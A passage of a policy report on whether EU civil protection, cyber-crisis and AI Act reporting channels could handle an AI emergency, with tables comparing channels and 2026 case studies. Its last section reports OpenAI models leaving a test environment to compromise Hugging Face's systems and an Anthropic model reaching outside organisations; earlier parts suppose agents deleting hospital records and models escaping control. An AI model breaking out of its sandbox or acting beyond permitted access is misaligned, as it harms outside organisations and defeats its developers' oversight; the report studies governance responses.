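| Hospitals cannot treat their patients | Medical teams, field hospitals, evacuation to other countries | Very little aircraft capacity for evacuation |
| Tap water is unsafe | Water purification teams from the pool | Countries can decline to send them |
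| Phone networks are down | Communications teams from the pool | Suited to small areas, not a national network |
| People have to leave their homes | Container towns and other shelters | 256 people per town |
| Nobody knows why the AI is failing | No dedicated capacity | Depends on spontaneous offers |

Water treatment teams would be useful if an AI system shut down a city's pumps. The Commission's 2014 rules for the pool describe a standard team that can purify 225,000 litres a day. At 15 litres per person, that is enough drinking and cooking water for 15,000 people, the population of a small town but far less than that of Lisbon.

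The last row matters most for an AI emergency. No type of equipment or team in rescEU deals with digital failures. The mechanism's technical support teams supply offices, telecommunications and transport to other responders, but they do not repair computers in places such as hospitals.

The ERCC can also send a European Union Civil Protection Team. The proposed new law, also on EU Monitor, defines this as a group of experts the ERCC selects, with technical support where necessary. The definition does not restrict the experts' fields, so it would allow the ERCC to include a machine learning engineer. But someone would have to find one, and the best candidates mostly work for AI companies.

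Countries could also offer AI specialists as the need arises, as they did with generators for victims of the war in Ukraine before rescEU had enough of them. For ordinary cyber work, a government can turn to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve by sending a separate request to ENISA. Latvia would therefore have to ask one office for generators and another for help with the software that caused the power cut.

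### Generators and patients from Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to the largest operation in the mechanism's history. According to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation (2026), a Polish think tank, all 27 member states offered help, and the Union used nearly every kind of rescEU equipment at once, including generators, transformers and medical supplies. The mechanism also coordinated the transfer of sick and wounded people from Ukraine to hospitals across the EU. A similar scheme could move intensive care patients out of a country whose hospital systems had failed.

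The auditors examined three deliveries of generators needed because of the war. The pool had no category for energy equipment and the spontaneous offers were far too small, so the Commission used rescEU. EU rules require the Commission to deploy energy equipment within 12 hours. All three deliveries missed this deadline because the Commission did not yet have all the details it needed for delivery when the receiving country accepted the offer.

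One of these requests was for 100 generators. Someone had entered the stock incorrectly in CECIS, so the first shipment contained only 97, and the other three followed two weeks later. The error did little harm, but it would have been more serious if the missing generators had been meant for three hospitals.

In February 2025 the EU's anti-fraud office recommended recovering more than €91 million of the €114 million intended for generators in one project, after finding inflated prices and unfair advantages for some contractors. When the auditors reported in May 2026, national investigations were still keeping the equipment in warehouses.

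The mechanism does much better with fires. All six firefighting deployments in the audit met their deadlines of three hours for rapid intervention and 24 hours otherwise. When Portugal asked for help on 16 September 2024, France, Spain and Italy sent eight aircraft. Six deployments are a small sample, but the contrast is plausible because countries lend each other firefighting planes every summer. They seldom ship generators, and they have even less practice with AI failures.

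### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, shortly after 12:30, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. The blackout affected 60 million people and was the EU's largest in at least 20 years, according to *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* by PISM, a Polish research institute. AI did not cause the blackout, but an AI failure in the grid could affect hospitals in a very similar way.

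There seems to be no public record of either country requesting aid through the mechanism, and no detailed account of what the ERCC did that day. The ERCC monitors disasters around the clock, so it presumably followed events and spoke to both governments.

The most important foreign help was electricity sent through cross-border power lines. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, explains that grid operators restored the supply with the help of power plants, such as hydroelectric ones, and connections to France and Morocco. Most customers had electricity again by the next morning. Even if the ERCC had received a request within an hour and met its 12-hour deadline, many of the generators would have arrived after power was restored.

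Generators are therefore most useful when an outage lasts for days, for instance because an AI controller has damaged transformers. During shorter outages, hospitals have to rely on the backup power they already have.

The blackout is also a good reason to define disasters without regard to their cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. The final report by 49 experts came out in March 2026, almost 11 months later. If aid had legally depended on the cause, Spain and Portugal could have waited most of a year to find out whether they qualified.

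### When everyone needs the same thing

The mechanism works best when a disaster strikes one region and the rest of Europe has equipment to spare. After a flood in Slovenia, for example, Spain's equipment is still available. But if hospitals in 15 countries use the same AI software and install a faulty update overnight, the countries that would normally help will be asking for help themselves.

In late February 2020, Italy asked for face masks through the mechanism to respond to COVID-19, and no member state offered any. Most expected to need their masks at home, and they did. The Commission added medical supplies to rescEU in March, and the first batch of about 90,000 masks went to Italy, Spain and Croatia in early May, about nine weeks after Italy's request. The batch was small even for Italy alone, which has about 60 million people.

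Governments then reformed the mechanism to prepare for disasters "affecting a majority of member states simultaneously", according to a 2020 Council statement on WiredGov. The resulting law, *Regulation 2021/836* (EU Monitor, 2021), lets the Commission buy some equipment itself in urgent cases. That helps in a pandemic that lasts for years, but it would be of little use in a two-day AI failure, because factories cannot build thousands of generators in that time.

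The reserve is larger now, and countries no longer depend entirely on each other's generosity. The European Court of Auditors counted 225 requests for assistance between 2022 and 2024. The mechanism turned down 18, only four of which came from member states. The auditors considered the refusals justified, but the reasons included planes already in use in other emergencies and medical items that rescEU did not yet stock. One would expect the same problems in a wider crisis, so a low refusal rate in ordinary years is weak evidence of how the mechanism would cope if half the member states asked for help at once.

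The Commission would also have incomplete information when choosing between countries. Some member states treat details of their needs and stocks as national security secrets, and the auditors found that this had already hampered planning for chemical and nuclear incidents. Where rescEU stocks are kept depends largely on which countries volunteer to host them, so a generator may be far from the hospital that needs it.

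Governments would be wise to find out which hospitals, utilities and emergency services depend on the same AI products before deciding how many generators to buy. If they base their plans on floods and fires, they will underestimate how many places could fail at the same time.

### The proposed new law and crisis hub

In March 2025, the Commission and the High Representative adopted the Preparedness Union Strategy, a plan for dealing with threats from war to pandemics. One of its 30 key actions was to revise the 2013 Decision, and the Commission proposed a replacement that July.

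The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would put civil protection and health emergencies under one law, with a budget of about €10.7 billion for 2028 to 2034, almost three times the current amount. It would also allow EU funding, under certain conditions, for crises that affect several sectors. According to EU Monitor's *Bijlagen bij COM(2025)548*, countries would still have to tell the Commission without delay when a disaster is likely to lead to a request for aid.

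The most relevant proposed change for AI is a Crisis Coordination Hub. It would build on the ERCC and improve the "anticipation, monitoring and response to complex crises", according to PreventionWeb's *Proposal to update the Regulation of the EU Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM)*. A failure that spread from an AI company to hospitals, ambulances and the power grid would be such a crisis. The ERCC can currently find generators, but connecting energy regulators, health ministries and the AI Office is not its main job.

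The Council of the EU's *Presidency progress report on the proposal for a Regulation* (2026) records member states' concerns that the hub might duplicate existing crisis bodies, have an unclear relationship with the ERCC and collect sensitive data. They also wanted a say in what it does. Cyprus, which held the Presidency, drafted compromises that renamed the hub the Cross-sectoral Crisis Support Hub. The change from "coordination" to "support" suggests that governments do not want the Commission to take charge.

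The concern about duplication is reasonable, since EU-CyCLONe, the IPCR and the ERCC already overlap. But none of the three is responsible for tracking an AI failure across every sector it affects. A hub with a small staff and a good contact list could do that without giving orders to anyone, though it is unclear whether it would. The AI Office would need a place in the hub, or at least on its contact list.

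The Cypriot drafts also set out an "all-hazards consequence management approach", which would preserve the best feature of the present law. The mechanism would cover all natural and human-induced hazards but concentrate on their effects.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament adopted its position on 12 November 2026 and asked for €12.42 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises* (2026). It wants 40% of the money for civil protection, 40% for health emergencies and 20% kept flexible. Eight days later, governments agreed a partial position, announced in the Council of the EU's *MFF 2028-2034* (2026). Their position leaves out the funding, which they are negotiating as part of the EU's long-term budget. A June draft of that budget gave the programme €10.24 billion.

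Parliament and the Council now have to agree on a common text. According to the legislative tracker BILL's *Union Civil Protection Mechanism and Union support for health emergency preparedness*, the new law would repeal the existing Decision from 1 January 2028, a month after the first of the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules start to apply. If an AI emergency happened before 2028, governments would have to rely on the ERCC in its current form.

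## How AI incident reports reach the crisis bodies

No EU law specifically requires the AI Office or a market surveillance authority to tell EU-CyCLONe, the CSIRTs Network, the ERCC or the Council about an AI incident. Nor does any law specifically require those bodies to tell the AI Office when they suspect that AI has caused a crisis. The closest thing to such a requirement is a general duty on governments to warn each other about disasters that could cross borders.

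A report could still reach the crisis bodies in minutes, because the Commission takes part in all of these arrangements. But that depends on an official realising that a colleague in another unit needs to know about it.

### Where the legal duties stop

Reports under the AI Act reach the Commission either through a market surveillance authority or directly from the provider of a general-purpose model. That provider must also inform national competent authorities "as appropriate". The Act defines these as the authorities that apply the Act, so the term doesn't cover CSIRTs, health ministries or civil protection services unless a country has given one of them that job.

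The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 mentions no crisis body. It lets the AI Board review how incident reporting works, which is useful after an emergency but not during one.

Cyber law has a similar gap in the other direction. Under NIS2, cyber authorities should cooperate, as far as possible, with the police, data protection authorities, financial supervisors and several others in their own country. These include authorities under other "sector-specific" EU laws, but the AI Act may not count as one because it applies to almost every sector. If a cyber authority finds that a company's breach of NIS2 may have exposed personal data, it must inform the data protection authority without undue delay, but there is no equivalent duty for AI.

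The strongest duty to notify is in Article 14 of the 2013 Decision on civil protection. When a disaster in one member state could affect others, its government must notify them without delay, and must also notify the Commission if the effects could be significant. If the faulty emergency-call software were killing people in Portugal and Spanish ambulance services used the same product, Portugal would have to warn Spain. The duty falls on the government as a whole, so a market surveillance authority that did not pass on a provider's report could put its government in breach.

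Article 14 does not apply where another EU law already covers the notification. Once the high-risk rules apply, a government could argue that Article 73 of the AI Act already covers it. This would be a poor reading, because an alert about a dangerous product goes to product inspectors rather than to the people who run emergency services.

Some EU laws on other subjects have better provisions for passing incident reports between authorities. Under DORA, the digital resilience law for financial firms, a supervisor that receives a bank's report of a major computer failure must pass the details to other bodies, including national cyber authorities where relevant. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, ENISA can forward a manufacturer's report to EU-CyCLONe.

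The Cyber Resilience Act may already be the quickest legal route from the maker of an AI product to a crisis network. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026 and cover apps and computer programs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A company that sells an AI app therefore has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident affecting the product's security. A failure that doesn't affect security, such as software ranking heart attacks as minor complaints, would not qualify.

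### The Commission as go-between

The AI Office and the Commission's cybersecurity policy staff are both in DG CONNECT, the digital policy department. The Commission takes part in both cyber networks, runs the ERCC from another department and attends the Council's crisis meetings. An AI Office official with an alarming report could reach any of these bodies through a colleague.

This is an advantage, and it would probably work if the report were obviously serious. It is less reliable for an ambiguous one. The AI Office might receive a first report that a model "may have contributed" to problems at two hospitals and spend days asking the provider for details before passing it on, while cyber officials one floor away might be looking for the cause of the same problems.

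The EU's cyber networks share a legal basis and a secretariat, but these formal links have not ensured good cooperation. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors found that a lack of formally defined roles was hampering cooperation between CSIRTs and EU-CyCLONe. The auditors judged the EU's detection of and response to significant cyber incidents only "partially effective" (RTP, *Falhas na partilha de informação dificultam resposta da UE a ciberataques*, 2026). The title of their report, posted in Spanish by the CDE Universitat de València (2026), attributes this to delays and scarce exchange of information. If two networks with a shared secretariat have this trouble, a phone call between AI and cyber officials is a weak basis for crisis management.

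Several other bodies could carry a warning, though none of them has that as a clear task.

The AI Office serves as the secretariat of the AI Board, whose tasks under the AI Act include cooperating with other EU networks, including those for cybersecurity. The European Commission's Action Plan of July 2026 suggests that governments work with the Board "as appropriate" when they assess how prepared critical infrastructure is. This suggestion concerns planning, and none of the plan's nine key actions connects AI incident reports to a crisis body.

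The Commission has also had a cyber situation centre since 2022. It would be a natural place for the AI Office to send a warning, though Muncaster reports that the auditors found it duplicating ENISA's work. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, cross-border cyber hubs must inform national authorities and the Commission about possible large-scale incidents. Delays in buying equipment and services meant that two of these hubs, ATHENA and ENSOC, were not yet operating when the auditors reported.

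ARGUS is the European Commission's internal alert system. The Commission describes it as a way to exchange information on emerging crises that affect several sectors, or on imminent threats, when these require EU action. In a major crisis, the Commission's president can use it to convene the departments concerned and put one commissioner in charge. This makes ARGUS the best existing tool for connecting the AI Office with the health, energy and civil protection departments. However, it dates from 2005 and was not designed with AI incident reports in mind. National governments do not take part in it, so an ARGUS alert about a dangerous model would reach the rest of the Commission but not a member state such as Portugal.

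Some countries have linked AI supervision to cyber crisis response by giving one agency both jobs. Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency is a market surveillance authority for AI, hosts the national CSIRT and helps to manage large cyber crises. In Finland, the transport and communications agency, Traficom, supervises some AI systems and houses the national cyber security centre. A report to either agency could reach EU-CyCLONe without first passing to another national authority. A country like Ireland, with 15 authorities for AI, has to do more to make this link. Governments that still have to designate an authority could reasonably see the link as a reason to choose their cyber agency.

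### What confidentiality rules allow

Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential business information, including in the incident reports that providers of general-purpose models send to the AI Office. Paragraph 4 makes an exception for warnings. This exception also applies to CSIRTs and cyber crisis authorities, because they are national authorities.

However, paragraph 4 only preserves rights that exist elsewhere. For a large cyber incident, NIS2 provides such a right, because EU-CyCLONe's job includes regular information exchange between member states and EU institutions. For a failure that is not a cyber incident, the Office would have to rely on the general treaty duty of the Union and its members to assist each other. That is a weaker legal basis, but a court seems very unlikely to punish a short warning that could save lives.

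The answer depends partly on who receives the information. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention ENISA or CERT-EU, but both handle confidential reports every day under their own secrecy rules, so the risk of telling them seems small. Private companies in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve are a harder case because they are not public authorities, yet they might be repairing a hospital's systems and so have the greatest need for the technical details. The simplest solution would be for the AI Office to ask the provider's permission, which a provider facing a public disaster would have good reason to give.

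A stricter rule applies to some AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. If disclosure would endanger public or national security, an authority must first consult both the organisation using the system and the national authority that supplied the information. This consultation could delay disclosure by a day.

In the other direction, NIS2 allows authorities to pass confidential business information to the Commission only where this is necessary to apply the directive. This would allow them to tell the AI Office that a certain model is deleting patient records, since the Office could help contain the incident. They probably could not hand over a hospital's full report to help the Office prepare a fine against the provider.

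Cyber teams also label what they share under the Traffic Light Protocol, an international scheme in which the sender decides who may see the information. Under the strictest label, red, only the individuals who received the information may use it. A Commission official who heard about a faulty model under a red label could not tell the AI Office without first asking the sender. Officials could avoid this problem by naming the AI product in a separate message with a looser label.

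The law therefore permits most of the sharing an emergency would require. National security laws are the larger obstacle, since they restrict what governments can tell each other and EU guidance cannot override them.

### The channels compared

The first body to learn about a failure usually lacks the power to stop the model, and the body with that power may not find out until all the others have.

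| Channel | Trigger | First deadline | First recipient | Power to compel | Events it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems (AI Act, Article 73) | A high-risk system causes one of four serious harms | 2, 10 or 15 days | Market surveillance authority | Can order a system off its national market | Reversible outages, near misses, and in practice everything before December 2027 |
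| General-purpose models (AI Act, Article 55) | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Escapes and thefts that have not yet caused harm; probably models still in testing |
| Cyber incidents (NIS2) | A significant incident at an organisation in a critical sector | 24 hours | National CSIRT or cyber authority | National authorities can give orders to the organisation; EU-CyCLONe cannot | Wrong answers from a system that is still working; many small incidents with one cause |
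| Civil protection (UCPM) | A country asks for help with a disaster | None for the request | ERCC | The Commission can send rescEU equipment, but has no power over companies | Slow harms, and disasters in countries that do not ask |
| Political coordination (IPCR) | The Presidency decides that a crisis needs political attention | None | Presidency | None over companies | Crises that nobody has brought to the Presidency |

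Suppose an AI agent starts deleting records at hospitals in four countries. The hospitals' CSIRTs should know within a day, but they have no power over the model. The AI Office could restrict the model the same day if it had the evidence, but under the Code the provider may have up to 15 days to report. If a CSIRT warned the AI Office directly, the office would not have to wait for the provider's report to learn of the incident.

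Other events fall outside almost every channel. For example, the IPCR might be the only one that clearly covers the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and the Presidency would have to learn of the theft before the IPCR could be used.

Small incidents that add up are a similar problem. The *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* from EuRepoC, a project that tracks cyberattacks, found that operations against the EU often stayed below the threshold for a large-scale incident but together strained whole systems. The number of operations fell slightly while the number of affected targets rose. A minor fault in a popular AI product could produce the same pattern, causing hundreds of organisations problems that are individually too small to report.

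### One failure, several reports

The gaps exist alongside a great deal of duplication. Suppose a bank's AI assistant, which runs on a general-purpose model, starts showing customers in three countries each other's account details. The bank takes its app offline. At least four reports could follow:

- The bank reports to its financial supervisor under DORA, within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.
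- The bank reports the leak of personal data to a data protection authority within 72 hours, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
- If another company made the app, that company may have to warn a CSIRT and ENISA within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act.
- If the model contributed to a large-scale infringement of customers' rights, its provider reports to the AI Office, within 15 days under the Code of Practice.

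The bank does not also have to report under NIS2, because DORA replaces it for financial firms. An assistant that answers customers' questions is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so Article 73 would probably not require a fifth report.

Companies dislike these overlapping reporting duties because the engineers who should be fixing the app have to help lawyers answer similar questions, worded differently, on several forms. Ruohonen and colleagues note earlier criticism that the law does not explicitly synchronise the various duties.

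Duplicate reports can help crisis managers. Four reports give someone four chances to notice that the incident is serious, and the app maker may know something that the bank doesn't. But each report goes to a different office. The financial supervisor might receive a report about a computer failure, the data protection authority one about a leak, and the AI Office one about a model. An official with one report may not know that the others exist.

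### The single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reduce this duplication by letting companies report incidents through one portal run by ENISA. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force.

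Under the proposal, the portal would forward each company's report to the right national authority, and the triggers and deadlines for reporting under NIS2 would stay the same (Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*). ENISA would provide the technical service and already has some experience, because the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform went into operation in September 2026 (Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026)).

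Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six sets of rules that the proposal would affect: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and eIDAS, the EU law on electronic identity. The AI Act is not on the list. The bank in the example could send its own two reports through the portal, but the model's provider would still report separately to the AI Office.

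DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) asks lawmakers to bring incident reports under the AI Act into the same system as cyber incident reports. The change is meant to save companies work, but it could also help in an emergency, because software could flag that a hospital and a model provider had reported the same event.

Several countries rejected an EU-level portal for reporting incidents because they considered it complex and a possible risk to national security (Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*). In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint paper, *Single Entry point for incident notifications*. Germany had already told its partners that it shared a position with France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to the comments collected in the Council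 of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). Cyprus, which then held the Council Presidency, suggested that ENISA run only an information point, and more than a dozen member states supported this.

Governments agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They want a national entry point in each member state and an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The position also includes provisions to ease cross-border reporting. Negotiations will start once Parliament has agreed its own position, so any change probably won't come soon.

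A portal with reports from every bank, hospital and power company in Europe would be a serious security risk. It would be a very attractive target, and an attacker who got in could see which organisations were in trouble. But 27 entry points would make it harder to spot a single cause behind failures in several countries, which is the most important task in an AI emergency. The size of that problem will depend largely on how quickly the national systems exchange reports.

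Neither version would cover AI incidents. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would amend the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws, but not the AI Act. Parliament could still ask for the AI Act to be included.

### Other arrangements that could open at once

A large AI failure could also set off several more specialised procedures.

National authorities use the Early Warning and Response System for health threats, and must post an alert within 24 hours of learning of a serious cross-border threat. The system covers threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin. AI is not on the list, but unexplained patient deaths might count as a threat of unknown origin until somebody found the fault in the software. Health officials could therefore be the first to notice a pattern in the deaths.

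For critical infrastructure, governments must tell the Commission about an incident that could significantly affect essential services in six or more member states. A separate Critical Infrastructure Blueprint, also non-binding, describes how they should coordinate their response. The financial sector was still developing its own framework in early 2025.

The Digital Services Act has a crisis mechanism for very large online platforms and search engines. When there is a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can require these companies to take measures for up to three months if a board of national regulators recommends it. Most crisis arrangements do not give the Commission this power over companies. The Commission could use it, for example, if ChatGPT's search function were spreading dangerous medical advice.

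Under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, the Council can declare an internal market emergency if the Commission proposes it. This would make sense only if an AI failure disrupted trade for weeks, for example by paralysing ports.

No rule settles which of these arrangements takes the lead. Inside the Commission, the president can choose a lead commissioner through ARGUS. Between governments, the Presidency can coordinate through the IPCR. Neither can take over other bodies' legal powers, so the AI Office would still make decisions about the AI model and health ministries would still run the hospitals. In the first hours, whichever department received the first calls would probably lead. If an AI failure caused a power failure, energy officials might be in charge of a problem they could not diagnose.

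### Proposed repairs

Most of the support for closer links comes from researchers and non-profits. No EU institution seems to have publicly proposed adding an AI annex to the Cyber Blueprint or making the AI Office pass its reports to EU-CyCLONe.

The most modest change would be to add an annex to the cyber plan. It could give the AI Office's contact details and list the questions a CSIRT should ask when it suspects an AI product. The electricity sector's procedure shows that specialised rules can work within the general cyber system. But the annex would not help with failures outside cyber law, including that of the emergency-call software.

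A duty to pass on reports would do more. DORA provides a model, and the wording could fit in a single article. The main design question is which reports to forward. ENISA's latest threat report covered 8,257 incidents from 2025, and 51% of the recorded incidents were denial-of-service attacks with little impact, according to Muncaster. If the AI Office forwarded everything, cyber authorities would learn to ignore its reports.

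Gomez and colleagues sensibly propose escalating three kinds of event immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: a model helping someone to make weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They borrow the idea from international health rules, under which a government must report a single case of smallpox. They argue that early escalation makes sense when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. An EU version could add any incident that affects at least two member states.

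Joint exercises would be the cheapest way to fix this. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, participants in that exercise already had to share information at the technical, operational and political levels. If AI officials joined the next edition, the organisers could send one of them a report that everyone else needed, and would know within an hour whether the informal links worked.

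The most ambitious option is a separate AI crisis protocol, with its own alert levels and a named body in charge. Nguyen, writing for The Future Society, argues for crisis preparedness in general, and the RAND researchers mentioned earlier want emergency plans for a loss of control. A protocol could cover events that no other arrangement covers, such as a model that has escaped but not yet harmed anyone.

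The case against new procedures is strong, particularly against a protocol. Ruohonen and colleagues cite research on "turf wars" between public bodies in a crisis, and note that nobody knows how quickly reports travel through the bureaucracy that receives them. The auditors found that the Commission's situation centre duplicated ENISA's work, a recent example of institutions adding a body without clearly dividing responsibilities. New procedures may also slow officials down by giving them another flowchart to consult and another meeting to attend.

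This objection applies much less to passing on a report. Sending a copy to EU-CyCLONe takes a few minutes, requires no meeting and leaves everyone's powers unchanged. The Commission could start without new legislation by instructing the AI Office to share urgent reports with the Commission's representatives in the cyber networks. It could also use the final guidance on Article 73 to ask market surveillance authorities to alert their national CSIRT. The draft guidance already has a line reserved for an alert system, and the Commission has until December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply, to finish it.

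## How the arrangements handled AI incidents in 2026

Four episodes in 2026 gave some evidence of how the European Union would handle an AI emergency. Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. An unknown attacker used an AI tool against the European Commission.

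None of the four incidents caused mass physical harm, and none is known to have triggered the Union's crisis arrangements. The Council's published list includes no IPCR activation for any of them, and there seems to be no public record of EU-CyCLONe activating. EU-CyCLONe does most of its work out of public view, so it may have done more than outsiders know.

| Episode | Who knew first | First known EU action | Main thing still undisclosed |
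|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, from April | Anthropic | CERT-EU's public warning of 21 April | How developers choose which European organisations get access |
| Hugging Face, July | The companies involved | The AI Office received OpenAI's report; its first known formal questions came in October | Whether the models reached any organisation in the EU |
| PHP flaws, October | Security researchers and PHP's developers | Unclear | What the two cyber networks did |
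| Attack on the Commission, October | The Commission | It took several applications offline | Who was responsible, and how much data they took |

### Mythos and the question of access

By April 2026 cyber authorities were worried about how well Mythos, Anthropic's new model, could find and exploit flaws in software. But a dangerous capability is not a serious incident under the AI Act until it leads to harm, so there was nothing to report through the channels described earlier.

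Technical bodies issued warnings instead. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre called for immediate action on Mythos. At EU level, CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* gave an early warning on 21 April. It cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw an average of seven days before a fix is available. In 2018 they took 63 days.

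European authorities that wanted to test Mythos themselves needed Anthropic's permission. In its July Action Plan, the European Commission complained that developers often don't explain how they decide who gets access to such models. It feared that authorities and operators of critical infrastructure might get access too late to strengthen their defences. The Commission accepted that safety can justify restrictions. Every additional user is another opportunity for misuse, but an agency that can't test a model has to rely on the developer's description of it. In its own paper on the subject, ENISA doesn't say whether it had been able to test Mythos.

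That paper, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* by ENISA (2026), is also one of the few public signs that EU-CyCLONe has worked on advanced AI. ENISA finished an internal draft on 4 May and sent it to EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs Network on 8 May. It had incorporated their first comments by 29 May and further comments from EU-CyCLONe by 11 June, and published the paper in July.

Two months is slow for a warning about attacks that ENISA measures in minutes. But national cyber authorities had the draft within four days, so the delay mostly affected the hospitals, power companies and software makers that had to wait for the public version. The networks' role was consultation, which is part of their ordinary work and not crisis management.

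ENISA's evidence is mainly about volume and speed. One company told the agency that it had catalogued about 80 software flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. After it began to use the most advanced AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. These figures come from a single unnamed company, and most of the flaws may never cause harm, but someone still has to check them. ENISA admits that its own capacity, like that of the national CSIRTs, may not be enough for a large surge.

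ENISA's most important warning for crisis planning is that national authorities may face "simultaneous surges in incidents exceeding national capacity", because NIS2 obliges many more organisations to report incidents just as AI is making attacks more frequent. ENISA asks, without answering, how a CSIRT should choose between incidents that all meet the legal threshold, and who would help the CSIRTs for particular sectors if the national team had no one to spare. It recommends that governments agree on priorities in advance, include companies in their crisis planning, arrange extra staff for surges, and rehearse handling several incidents at once.

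EU cyber law is poorly suited to such a surge because it applies the threshold for a large-scale incident to each incident separately. If 300 Portuguese companies suffered unrelated AI-enabled attacks in one week, the attacks might together overwhelm the Portuguese CSIRT, although no single one would come close to the threshold. EU-CyCLONe could probably still activate, since it sets its own procedures, but someone would have to argue that 300 small incidents amount to one large-scale incident.

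ENISA also points out that faster repairs are risky. Committees that approve software changes cannot meet within the few minutes available to stop an automated attack, so operators of critical services may have to let updates install automatically. Such an update could break the system it was meant to protect, and the CrowdStrike outage showed how widely a single bad update can spread.

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Any European hospital or security team that depended on one of them would have had to manage without it for almost three weeks, and no European authority had a say in the decision.

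### The Action Plan of July

The European Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July, six days after the models returned. The plan warned that Europe could remain a "vulnerable user" of AI systems that others can suddenly switch off.

The main response is the European Blueprint for structured access, which the Commission is drawing up with ENISA and plans to finish by the end of 2026. It is unrelated to the Cyber Blueprint. It will advise developers on how to give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and will include criteria for different kinds of user, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers. The Commission also wants developers to tell European organisations early about any restricted release they are planning.

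The access blueprint will not be binding, so Anthropic or OpenAI could ignore its criteria. Its most useful part may be the contingency measures for a withdrawal of access, because those depend mainly on Europeans, though they would have been more useful in June. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states, which would give Europe some bargaining power with a developer but none with a foreign government that had banned the export.

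Several of the plan's other measures would help to prevent an emergency:

- ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to open a secure platform by the end of 2026 where authorities and companies can test AI for cyber defence.
- ENISA is to explore how AI developers could share more of what they know about threats.
- Member states should convert unused help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve into preventive work, such as scanning for flaws.

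A country that uses its share of the Reserve's hours for scanning in spring will not have those hours to respond to an attack in autumn. Scanning may still be worthwhile, given how many flaws AI is finding.

The Commission took about three months to produce the plan in response to Mythos, which is quick for a Commission strategy. But the plan consists of projects and guidance, and several of the projects had less than six months to produce something. It doesn't give EU-CyCLONe or the IPCR any new task for when somebody uses a model like Mythos against several countries.

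### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach that month and informed the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The date of its report doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it met the Code of Practice's deadlines. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

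The AI Office could do little with the information at first, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. The next steps came slowly.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents. He replied that the developers should "get their house in order" and that the AI Act was "fully enforced", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Regnier added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. Regnier's claim about enforcement was true of the rules on general-purpose models, but the high-risk rules had been postponed until December 2027.

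In October the Commission began asking formal questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen revealed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how people's use of models is monitored. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, adds that the Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient.

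By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking for more information: how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

At the start of December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research.

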